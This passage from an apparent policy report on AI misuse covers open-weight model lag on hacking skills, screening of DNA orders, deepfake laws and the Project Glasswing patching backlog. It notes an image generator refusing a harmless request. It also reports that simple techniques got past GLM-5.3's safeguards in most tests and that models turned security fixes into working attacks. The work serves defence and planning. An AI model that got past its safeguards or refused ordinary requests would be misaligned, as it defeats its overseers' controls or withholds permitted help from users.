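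Open-weight models can also be only a few months behind closed models and still be much less capable. In June 2026, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*). GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, but by then the best closed model scored 60. Defenders with access to the best closed models may therefore still have much better tools than attackers.

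### What a general index hides

The lag can differ between capabilities, so a planner worried about hacking needs the lag for hacking specifically. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities resembled those of a closed model from December 2025, while its cyber abilities resembled those of one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 came out in June 2026, so it was about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber abilities.

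AISI tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or reverse-engineering a program, and it did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks against whole networks, it did only as well as a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

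The general index may overstate how dangerous Kimi K3.1 Pro is. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data before publishing the weights, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The 64-day lag is therefore weak evidence of how well the model can hack. However, *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026) notes that the company kept the model's general coding skills, and anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing skills back in.

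Estimates of the lag also miss unreleased models. Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, in which case the true technical lag is longer. But a hospital or a bank can't use those extra months to prepare if only one company knows about them. Pilz and colleagues recommend that governments arrange for the biggest developers to share such information, which would give others some of that time to prepare.

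Better tools can also make a model more dangerous after its release. The security company Semgrep tested how well models find a common flaw that lets one user open another user's records. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* reports the results as F1 scores, which fall when a model misses flaws or raises false alarms. GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain prompt, while Anthropic's best entry scored 37%. GPT-5.5 scored 61% inside Semgrep's software, which lists the places where a program accepts requests and directs the model to them.

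Semgrep warned that this was one run on one dataset, covering one kind of flaw. Still, the difference between a plain prompt and good software was much larger than the difference between GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's model. Someone could therefore end a buffer by writing a better tool, even without a new model.

Hardware requirements give defenders some extra time. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters, which take up about 1,500 gigabytes even at half a byte each, while a gaming graphics card holds a few dozen gigabytes. By Mozilla's count, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 points below. This mostly holds back individuals, because a criminal group can rent servers. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the frontier's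 performance within a year.

### One buffer from end to end: Claude Mythos Preview

According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Claude Mythos Preview was the first AI model that could build sophisticated working attacks on software from start to finish without human help. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and expected many other companies to have similar ones within six to twelve months, which would be between October 2026 and April 2027.

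Some experts may have foreseen the capability, but for most organisations the buffer began with the announcement. It is harder to say when the buffer ended.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview | 0 |
| 27 July | Moonshot's deadline for publishing Kimi K3's weights | 111 |
| About 28 August | Z.ai's planned date for publishing GLM-5.3's weights | 143 |
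| 29 September | Anthropic researchers write that similar models have arrived | 175 |
| 7 October | Anthropic's six-to-twelve-month window opens | 183 |

Closed rivals caught up first. SC Media reported that by the summer OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had surpassed Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks. The buffer remained because OpenAI limited access to the model's strongest cyber abilities.

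Kimi K3 was a borderline case. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps in one of ten attempts. Mythos Preview had been the first model to do so, in April. On ExploitBench, however, Kimi K3 did not gain full control of the target in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

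Even at a success rate of one in ten, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Success was easier in the exercise than it would be in reality, because the simulated network had no active defenders and nothing happened when the model set off an alarm.

There is a stronger case that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ended the buffer. According to EvoLink, an AI vendor, Z.ai released the previous model's weights on launch day but planned to hold back GLM-5.3's for about two weeks, until around 28 August, because of the model's cyber skills. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that Z.ai published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, found that GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between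 64% and 100% of the time.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its own caution was worthwhile. Independent tests found a wider gap. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3's score on Epoch's cyber index matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Counting back from late August puts that level in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

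GLM-5.3 can do the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview, though probably less well. That is enough for many threat models. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The buffer had therefore ended for anyone concerned about attackers exploiting a fix before it reaches users.

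If the buffer ended in late August, it lasted about 143 days, or just under five months, which is shorter than the low end of Anthropic's forecast. A company that needed 30 days to plan its repairs and 90 to install them had 23 days to spare. Companies with early access to Mythos Preview started from a better position. An organisation that waited until the forecast window opened in October was more than a month late.

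The lag here depended partly on a few companies' decisions. Z.ai delayed releasing its model's weights by two weeks, and two months later Moonshot chose to publish a model with reduced hacking skills. If Z.ai had also reduced its model's hacking skills, the lag might have been longer. A forecast that treats the lag as a steady trend can therefore be too long or too short.

On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two closed OpenAI models had broken into a much better protected simulated network, with no deliberately planted way in, in every completed run. If the four-to-seven-month lag AISI measured in the summer still holds, open-weight models would reach this level by about the middle of 2027. AISI warned that its summer figure does not predict how soon open-weight models will match sudden jumps like Mythos Preview's, but planners can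 reasonably assume that the next buffer has begun.

### When replacement takes years

Five months is enough time to repair a good deal of software, but replacing the cryptography used to keep messages secret and verify that software updates are genuine would take much longer.

In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public. In *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026), they said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks.

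Replacing a cryptographic method is slow because experts must agree on a substitute, software companies must build it in, and the owners of every affected device must update or discard it. In 2005 researchers showed that SHA-1, a method that websites used to prove their identity, was weaker than its designers had intended. The major web browsers kept accepting it for that purpose until 2017.

Suppose a replacement takes five years and attackers can find the same weaknesses in one. The usable time is then minus four years, and starting a few months earlier hardly changes it. Nobody outside the companies can estimate with much confidence how long attackers will need. The open-weight lag is a poor guide because it compares public models, and the discoveries may have depended on unreleased models and expert help. Secrecy should delay attackers somewhat, since they have to rediscover each weakness,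 but every capable rival learned from the announcement that there was something to find.

Someone who records encrypted messages today can read them later if an attack on the encryption becomes available. Changing the encryption in the meantime will not protect messages already recorded, so for some secrets the deadline for changing it has already passed. An organisation should therefore start with the information that must stay secret for decades when it moves to stronger encryption, even if it cannot say when the weaknesses will become widely known.

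## Avoidance: making harmful use harder or more costly

Avoidance reduces the number of attempted attacks, which helps when there is too little time to protect every likely victim. A company or government can do this either by withholding something an offender needs besides the AI or by making punishment likely enough that fewer people try.

Bernardi and colleagues relate these forms of avoidance to two ideas from military strategy. Deterrence by denial means convincing an opponent that an attack is too difficult to be worth attempting. Deterrence by punishment means convincing an opponent that the penalty for an attack would outweigh the gain.

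Avoidance only loosely resembles military denial. Denial in the military sense depends on what the opponent believes, whereas a chemical supplier that refuses to sell to a poisoner prevents the poisoning even if the poisoner had never heard of the rule. Military denial also includes strong defences, because a criminal who expects a filter to catch every email may not bother to write any. A company that installs a filter should therefore look for fewer successes per attempt and perhaps fewer attempts.

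### The chance of getting caught

Suppose the penalty for an offence is two years in prison, and the police catch one offender in 1,000. Offenders then serve an average of 0.73 days per offence. Doubling the sentence raises that average to 1.46 days. Keeping the sentence at two years but catching one offender in 20 raises it to 36.5 days.

Real offenders don't seem to follow this arithmetic, which implies that making a sentence 50 times as long would deter as well as catching 50 times as many people. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, found much more consistent evidence that certainty deters than that severity does. Deterrence came mainly from the chance that the police would catch the offender, and making long sentences even longer seemed to add little.

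Much of this evidence comes from ordinary policing, such as extra patrols in high-crime areas, so it may not fully apply to people who offend online. The general lesson probably still holds, because someone who doesn't expect to be caught has little reason to care about the maximum sentence.

The threat of punishment also deters only those who fear it. It does little against an attacker who expects to die, and it is unclear how punishment could apply to an AI agent that nobody directed to do harm. For the worst attacks, defenders have to rely mainly on denial.

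### What DNA suppliers check

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can order it online by sending a company a sequence of letters, each standing for one nucleotide (a chemical unit of DNA). The company builds the molecule and mails it. An AI model can help someone design a dangerous sequence, but the design is harmless until someone makes it. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) therefore treats synthesis as the key point for intercepting misuse.

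When suppliers of genetic material screen an order, they use software to look for sequences of concern, which are stretches linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. They also check the customer's identity, and staff look into any order the software flags. Staff may still approve a flagged order, since vaccine researchers have good reasons to order parts of a virus. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, UK guidance for some organisms tells suppliers to ask for proof that the customer is legally authorised to have the sequence.

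The need for such checks became obvious in 2006, when a supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without properly vetting the order. An industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, has since set common rules for its members. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reported in 2024 that these members made up most of the world market. They screened orders, but no government required them to.

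### Who has to screen in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a policy that will require anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main terms. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more, verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening software.

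The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's laboratory. A certified machine must run only jobs that a verified screening system has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

The penalties fall on the buyers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Punishment is used here to support denial, because a bioterrorist may be impossible to find or frighten, while a university is easy to find and has a great deal of federal money to lose.

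These obligations phase in gradually and take full effect in October 2027. The policy doesn't require screening for private buyers, and a supplier that serves only private buyers has little reason to pay for it. An estimated 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole market.

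Elsewhere the rules are mostly weaker or unfinished. Mehta and Hopkins report that the UK has only voluntary guidance and that New Zealand's bill has stalled. The European Union is considering a law that would fine suppliers up to 5% of their annual global revenue, but Mehta and Hopkins don't expect it to be adopted until 2027. China has no national policy, although some of its large suppliers have joined the consortium. So as of December 2026, most screening is still voluntary.

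### How much the checks catch

Tests of suppliers and tests of software have given very different results. In 2023 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's approval, placed test orders with 38 suppliers. Only two stopped the order.

The best-known software test, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025), found that screening tools missed thousands of AI-redesigned versions of harmful proteins. The researchers worked with the tools' makers on a software update before they published. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a report from the same project, gives an average detection rate of 97% after the update for the designs that computer predictions rated as more likely to work.

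In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) then tested four updated tools on shorter stretches of DNA. They used 5,505 sequences of concern and 1,036 harmless ones, and scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 means every label is right and 0 means the labels are no better than chance. At 50 nucleotides, the minimum length in the new US policy, scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8.

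On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that is equally accurate on both would score 0.8 if it labeled 90% of them correctly and 0.5 if it labeled 75% correctly. Two of the four tools did well without further changes. Another missed too many dangerous sequences, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though alternate versions of both did better.

This test used only redesigned sequences that at least three of the four tools had caught at full length. The results therefore show whether the tools still detect shorter pieces, but they are little evidence of how many designs the tools would miss altogether.

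Failing to detect a design matters only if the protein works. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, tested harmless proteins in the laboratory and found that AI design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept working and escaped detection. Wittmann and colleagues expect this protection to weaken as design tools improve. Software that directly predicts what a sequence does could replace today's detection methods, but none is ready for use.

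At least in 2023, suppliers seem to have been a bigger problem than the software. The 97% and two in 38 figures are not directly comparable, because the two kinds of test used different material at different times and the update came after the supplier test. But good software doesn't help if a supplier doesn't run it or if nobody follows up its warnings. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that 90% of suppliers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests by 2030. More tests of suppliers would show how far they are from that target, and the US policy directs NIST to run them.

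### Other suppliers, other countries and honest customers

Monrad and colleagues also want more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030. If exactly 80% did, an offender choosing a company at random would face a check four times in five, but one who knew which companies didn't screen could avoid checks entirely, because offenders need only one supplier.

For this reason Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. That is hard to reconcile with certification. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that the US health department will publish a list of certified suppliers. Honest laboratories need the list to know where they can buy, but it also makes uncertified suppliers easier to identify. The problem shrinks as more suppliers are certified, which is a strong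 argument for covering the whole market.

The size of the US market should help limit displacement abroad. American buyers account for roughly 30% to 40% of purchases worldwide, and foreign suppliers that want their business have to meet American rules. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that US regulation could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders. That seems optimistic for the current policy, which leaves out private buyers.

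Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, points out another gap: the rules apply to new benchtop synthesisers but not to the many already in laboratories. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026), a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*, reports this criticism and adds that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but doesn't require them to.

Honest customers bear much of the burden of screening. Suppose a supplier receives 10,000 harmless orders a month and its software wrongly flags 2% of them. Staff then have to examine 200 orders, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each, and those customers wait longer for their DNA. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also expects the new policy to give universities' biosafety officers much more work.

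Under a voluntary system, only careful suppliers pay for this labour. The added cost matters more as DNA gets cheaper, because screening becomes a larger share of the price. This helps explain why leaders of American DNA companies joined the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in an open letter calling for a legal requirement. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes the letter.

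A universal rule can also favour big companies, which can more easily pay for compliance. Free screening software would reduce that advantage, although someone would still have to examine the flagged orders. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes one such system.

### Punishing people who make sexual deepfakes

Denial works much less well against sexual deepfakes, which are fake images or videos of a real person naked or in a sexual act. The offender needs only the AI and a photograph of the victim, and most people have photographs online. Governments have therefore relied heavily on punishment. Anderljung and Hazell noted in 2023 that several jurisdictions had introduced laws or voluntary rules, and the US and the UK have since gone further.

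The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish an intimate image of someone, whether real or AI-generated, without their consent. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish such an image is also a crime under the Act. The Act also requires platforms to take down reported images, which is a remedy rather than a form of avoidance.

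In England and Wales, sharing a sexual deepfake without consent has been a crime since January 2024. Creating one without consent, or asking someone else to, has also been a crime since early 2026. The ban on creation lets the police act before an image spreads, but it is harder to enforce because victims can't report images they don't know about.

To judge whether these laws deter anyone, we would want to know how many people make such images and what share of them the police identify. Bengio and colleagues found good documentation of the harm but limited systematic data on how common it is. In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 "nudification" websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. The office said that people had visited the sites more than 200 million times in six months. That number suggests heavy use, though one person can make many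 visits and a visit doesn't always produce an image.

South Korean police reported catching 682 people for deepfake sex crimes in 2024, of whom 548 were teenagers. About a hundred were under 14, too young for criminal punishment. Without a count of all offenders, we can't calculate an offender's chance of being caught.

That chance probably varies a lot. When pupils pass an image around a school, somebody usually knows who made it, but if a stranger posts one from an anonymous account in another country, the police may never find out who did it. A school can raise the chance by making it easy for pupils to report an image and by responding quickly, which is likely to deter a fifteen-year-old more than a longer maximum sentence would. For strangers, much depends on whether the image can be traced. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could make it possible to trace a model's output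 to the user when the police have a warrant, but this would reduce users' privacy and wouldn't work on someone who runs an altered model at home.

### Is an app ban avoidance?

The European Union's ban on nudification apps and AI-made child sexual abuse material began to apply on 2 December 2026, according to a European Commission announcement that month. The ban is too recent for there to be evidence of its effect.

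The part of such a ban that removes an app from the market is a limit on diffusion, because users lose access to an AI tool, though it resembles avoidance in making a harmful act more difficult. Fining the seller also limits diffusion, because the threat of a fine discourages the sale and so keeps the product from users. A penalty for the person who makes the image is avoidance, since the tool remains available.

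Removing an app probably stops people who would use a simple website but wouldn't set up an image model themselves. Removal will achieve less as image models become easier to set up. The criminal law can still be enforced against someone who uses another tool, if the police can find them.

Users can also move to another app. According to the San Francisco city attorney, ten of the 16 sites in the lawsuit had gone offline or become inaccessible from California by mid-2025. A site that only blocks California is still open to everybody else, and a closed site may come back under a new name, so counting closures would overstate the lawsuit's success. Better measures would be total visits to all such tools, including new ones, and surveys that ask people whether they have been victims.

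Banning an app made only to undress strangers in photos takes little away from honest users, but makers of general image tools may also block harmless requests to stay within the law. In 2023 Anderljung and Hazell found that OpenAI's image generator refused to draw Joe Biden announcing his campaign in a funny hat. Filters may well be more precise now, but a regulator should still check how many harmless requests they refuse.

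### Choosing between denial and punishment

A planner should look for a scarce input, meaning something that the offender needs, cannot easily make and must get from a few suppliers. Export controls connected to the Chemical Weapons Convention focus on chemicals and their ingredients because information about poisons is much harder to contain. In the voice fraud example, recordings of the director are easy to find, but the fraudster also needs a bank account to receive the money. Banks can make it harder to open an account under a false name, and social networks can similarly check the identity of people opening new accounts. If no input is scarce, as with sexual deepfakes, trying to restrict access to inputs will probably not work well.

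If the police identify almost no offenders, a government should spend money on investigators, easier reporting or cooperation with foreign police before it lengthens sentences. If offenders will remain out of reach, it can hold responsible someone else involved who can be found and has something to lose, as the US policy does with universities. This works only if that person or organisation can prevent the harm. Punishing a bank that ignores obvious warning signs may reduce fraud, but punishing it for fraud it couldn't have noticed mostly gives it a reason to turn customers away.

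A screening rule can be stricter when few honest people want the thing it controls. Almost everyone who orders DNA has a legitimate reason, so DNA screening has to let nearly all of them through quickly. Before choosing a rule, it helps to work out how many honest customers it will stop, how long they will wait, and whether they can appeal. If the delays are long enough, honest customers will start looking for suppliers that don't check, and those suppliers will grow.

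## Defence: stopping a harmful use from succeeding

Some offenders will find a supplier that doesn't check its customers, and some don't fear prison. Defence lowers the chance that their attempts cause the initial harm.

Defenders can remove the weakness that an attack relies on, detect the attack in time to stop it, or prepare the people whom attackers target. A software company removes a weakness when it repairs a flaw in its code. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a case of detection at a bank with early access to the model Mythos Preview. After someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls, the model helped the bank notice and stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million. Preparing people can mean training them to recognise a fraudulent email, or giving them a login method that protects them even if they are fooled.

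### The cyberterrorism example since 2024

Bernardi and colleagues give a cyberterrorism example in which a terrorist group uses AI to attack an essential service such as the power grid. They suggest defending against this with AI that finds and repairs software flaws, and with networks through which organisations share information about attacks. They list better intrusion detection under avoidance, but by their own definitions it fits defence at least as well, because an intruder who is already inside has made the attempt and may not have damaged anything yet.

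In 2024, Bernardi and colleagues could say only that language models might make cyberattacks easier. By April 2026, Mythos Preview could build complete attacks by itself. Evidence about AI that repairs software has also grown considerably, and some of it comes from a competition they cited as an example of preparing early.

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with its counterpart for health. Teams built systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in it.

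According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. They took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, and produced 11 patches for them. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later counted 25 such flaws, of which the systems had patched 12.

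The contest was easier than ordinary repair work in some ways. The organisers supplied test programs that gave the systems a way into the code, and one basic technique could solve about half of the planted flaws. The $152 figure also excludes the cost of building the systems and having people check the patches.

AI-written patches need careful checking. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two simpler AI agents, along with inputs that triggered each flaw. They ran automatic tests on the resulting patches, and then two people reviewed the ones that passed. The reviewers rejected 20 of one agent's 53 patches and 26 of the other's 57. Some patches stopped the program from crashing but left the underlying fault in place, and one made an image library draw the wrong colours along edges.

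The two agents cost about $341 to run, while the human review took two person-weeks. Both agents used a model from early 2025, so current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes, but somebody still has to find out which patches are wrong.

### Project Glasswing: 38,000 candidates and 629 patches

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 so that defenders could use Mythos Preview before attackers had a similar model (Anthropic, 2026). The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and about 50 organisations had access at first. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (2026) reports that in October the company merged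 the project with its other access programme for security professionals and created three levels of access.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding flaws over ten times as fast as before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 10,000 the partners have repaired, because the public figures leave out what companies quietly patch in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*).

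The publicly available figures come from a separate effort in which Anthropic uses Mythos Preview and its other models to search open-source software. The May figures are from The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch* (2026), and the November figures are from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard. The last column gives the average daily increase over the 164 days between the two sets of figures.

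| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 | Added per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by the maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | 3 |

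For each new patch, the models found about 28 new candidate flaws. The number of reported flaws without a patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. At three patches a day, maintainers would need roughly four years to clear that backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch. But the project was only six weeks old, and this average could include only flaws already patched. Maintainers had patched just 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers were still early in the 90 days they usually get before the details become public. By November, only 12% of all reported flaws had a patch, up from 6%.

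Some maintainers patch a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches is probably higher than the count. Anthropic removed duplicates from the November totals, so they aren't perfectly comparable with May's.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats it. That count covers only the findings whose details Anthropic has made public, so 629 is the better estimate. VulnCheck also takes some 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding the flaws first, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own.

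VulnCheck's more informative example is curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainers rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. The reports came from a service that sends findings to maintainers without an outside check, so the rejections are consistent with 94% of reviewed findings being real. But they show that maintainers may have to do a lot of work to find a few minor flaws.

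VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Most of the flaws may have been of little use to attackers, or defenders may have repaired them in time. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier criticises the company for withholding the details that would let others judge. Withholding details of an unrepaired flaw is normal practice, and Anthropic does publish a coded fingerprint of many findings in advance so that outsiders can later check that it hasn't altered them.

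### Why repair is slower than discovery

People have to check each candidate before anyone repairs it. A reviewer reproduces the problem, judges how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. Anthropic pays six firms to do this and says human review is the step that limits its pace. Since 94% of reviewed findings prove real, reviewers spend most of their time confirming correct findings. Skipping the review would pass the same work on to maintainers, as happened with curl.

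Maintainers have little time to repair flaws. Many are volunteers, and several asked Anthropic to report them more slowly. The share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91% in May to 71% in November. Companies with paid staff can repair their own code much faster. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for businesses, customers used it to patch over 2,100 flaws.

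*How to fix a bug in a fix* (Silvanovich, 2026) draws on the experience of Google's security research team, Project Zero, to describe how large software companies develop and release patches. In an emergency, a company can usually confirm a flaw and write a patch quickly, but testing and delivery take longer. A faulty update can leave a phone unable to start, or even to receive the next update. Companies therefore often send an update to a few users first and wait to see whether it causes problems.

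Users then have to install the update. Many devices check for updates only at set intervals, and people put off restarting their computers. Sometimes there is no update to install, because developers have repaired a flaw in a project's main code but not in a released version. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses such cases.

A published patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. The software industry usually waits about 45 days after a patch before publishing details of the flaw, which gives users time to update. The wait protects them less now that a model like GLM-5.3 can work out an attack from the patch itself.

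Old equipment may never get a patch. A hospital scanner or a water pump controller can run for decades, and its manufacturer may have stopped supporting the software or gone out of business. The owner can disconnect the machine from the internet, limit which computers can reach it, or replace it. If the owner does none of these, finding more flaws in the machine mainly helps attackers.

Companies can save time in an emergency by preparing a switch that turns off a feature remotely. In 2019 Apple discovered that a flaw in Group FaceTime let callers eavesdrop, and it used this method to disable the feature until it had a fix. A company can test its software with the feature on and off in advance, so it doesn't have to send out untested code during the emergency. Users lose the feature until the flaw is fixed.

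### Training staff to spot phishing

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of how well anti-phishing training worked for 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a US hospital system. Over eight months in 2023, the hospital system sent each employee about one simulated phishing email a month.

The hospital system randomly assigned employees to five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link in an email saw a training page. The page was either plain text or an interactive exercise, and its advice was either general or about the email the employee had just fallen for. Employees in the fifth group saw only an error message.

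Training reduced the share of people who clicked on phishing emails by an average of 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more. 1.8% clicked on a request to update an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. By the end of the study, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

The training had little chance to work. Only staff who clicked received it, typically about 10% in a given exercise. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them.

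People who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than people who started one but didn't finish. The finishers may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people who finished the plain-text page did no better than those who didn't. Making everyone finish an exercise might therefore help, but nobody tested that.

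A small reduction could be worthwhile if few fraudulent emails arrived, but HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that the same hospital system receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if filtering were 99.9% successful, roughly 15,000 malicious emails could get through. In the untrained group, the ten emails fooled an average of about 14% of recipients. If the 15,000 were equally convincing, training would reduce clicks from roughly 2,100 a month to 1,800.

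### Making the click harmless

The researchers recommended technical measures instead, according to HR Dive. One was a password manager that fills in a password only at the correct web address, so it would leave the box empty on a convincing copy of the hospital's login page.

They also recommended two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password. A code sent by text message is a weaker form, because an employee can type it into the fake page and the attacker can immediately enter it on the real one. A passkey or hardware security key prevents this. Either one uses a separate secret for each web address to answer a challenge from the site, without revealing the secret. A fake site has a different address, so it can't get an answer that would work on the real site.

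Security keys are passive protection, the kind Baker and Haddon favoured for cars, because they work even when an employee has been completely fooled. The trial didn't test them, so it gives no figure to compare with the 1.7 points. But how they work is a good reason to buy them before buying more training.

Keys protect logins, but they don't stop an employee from opening a malicious file or a clerk from paying a fraudster who sounds like the director. An attacker might also persuade the help desk to register a new key. A company needs separate checks for each of these attacks, such as a second approval for large payments.

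### Does AI help attackers or defenders more?

Bernardi and colleagues give a reason for optimism, which is that defenders who get the best models first could repair flaws faster than attackers with older models can exploit them. Defenders can also examine their own code and fix any flaws before releasing it, so nobody has to install a patch. Anthropic hopes that defenders will end up with a permanent advantage.

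On the other hand, an attacker may need only one unrepaired flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. An attacker also doesn't need a volunteer's approval or have to worry about breaking the victim's software. Glasswing's open-source figures support this more pessimistic view for now, while Mozilla's repairs to Firefox support the optimists.

A simple formula helps to explain how both can be right:

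flaws attackers can use = flaws they discover per month × months until users install a repair

Suppose attackers discover ten flaws a month in a product, and each stays open for three months until it is repaired. At any time, attackers have 30 open flaws to choose from. If AI lets them discover ten times as many flaws but also halves the repair time, they have 150 to choose from (100 a month × 1.5 months). To get back to 30, defenders would have to cut the repair time to about nine days.

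Flaws are harder to fix when they affect many separate systems. A company that runs a website can repair it once for all its users, but a flaw in a component inside a million devices may need action from thousands of owners, and each device remains exposed until its owner acts.

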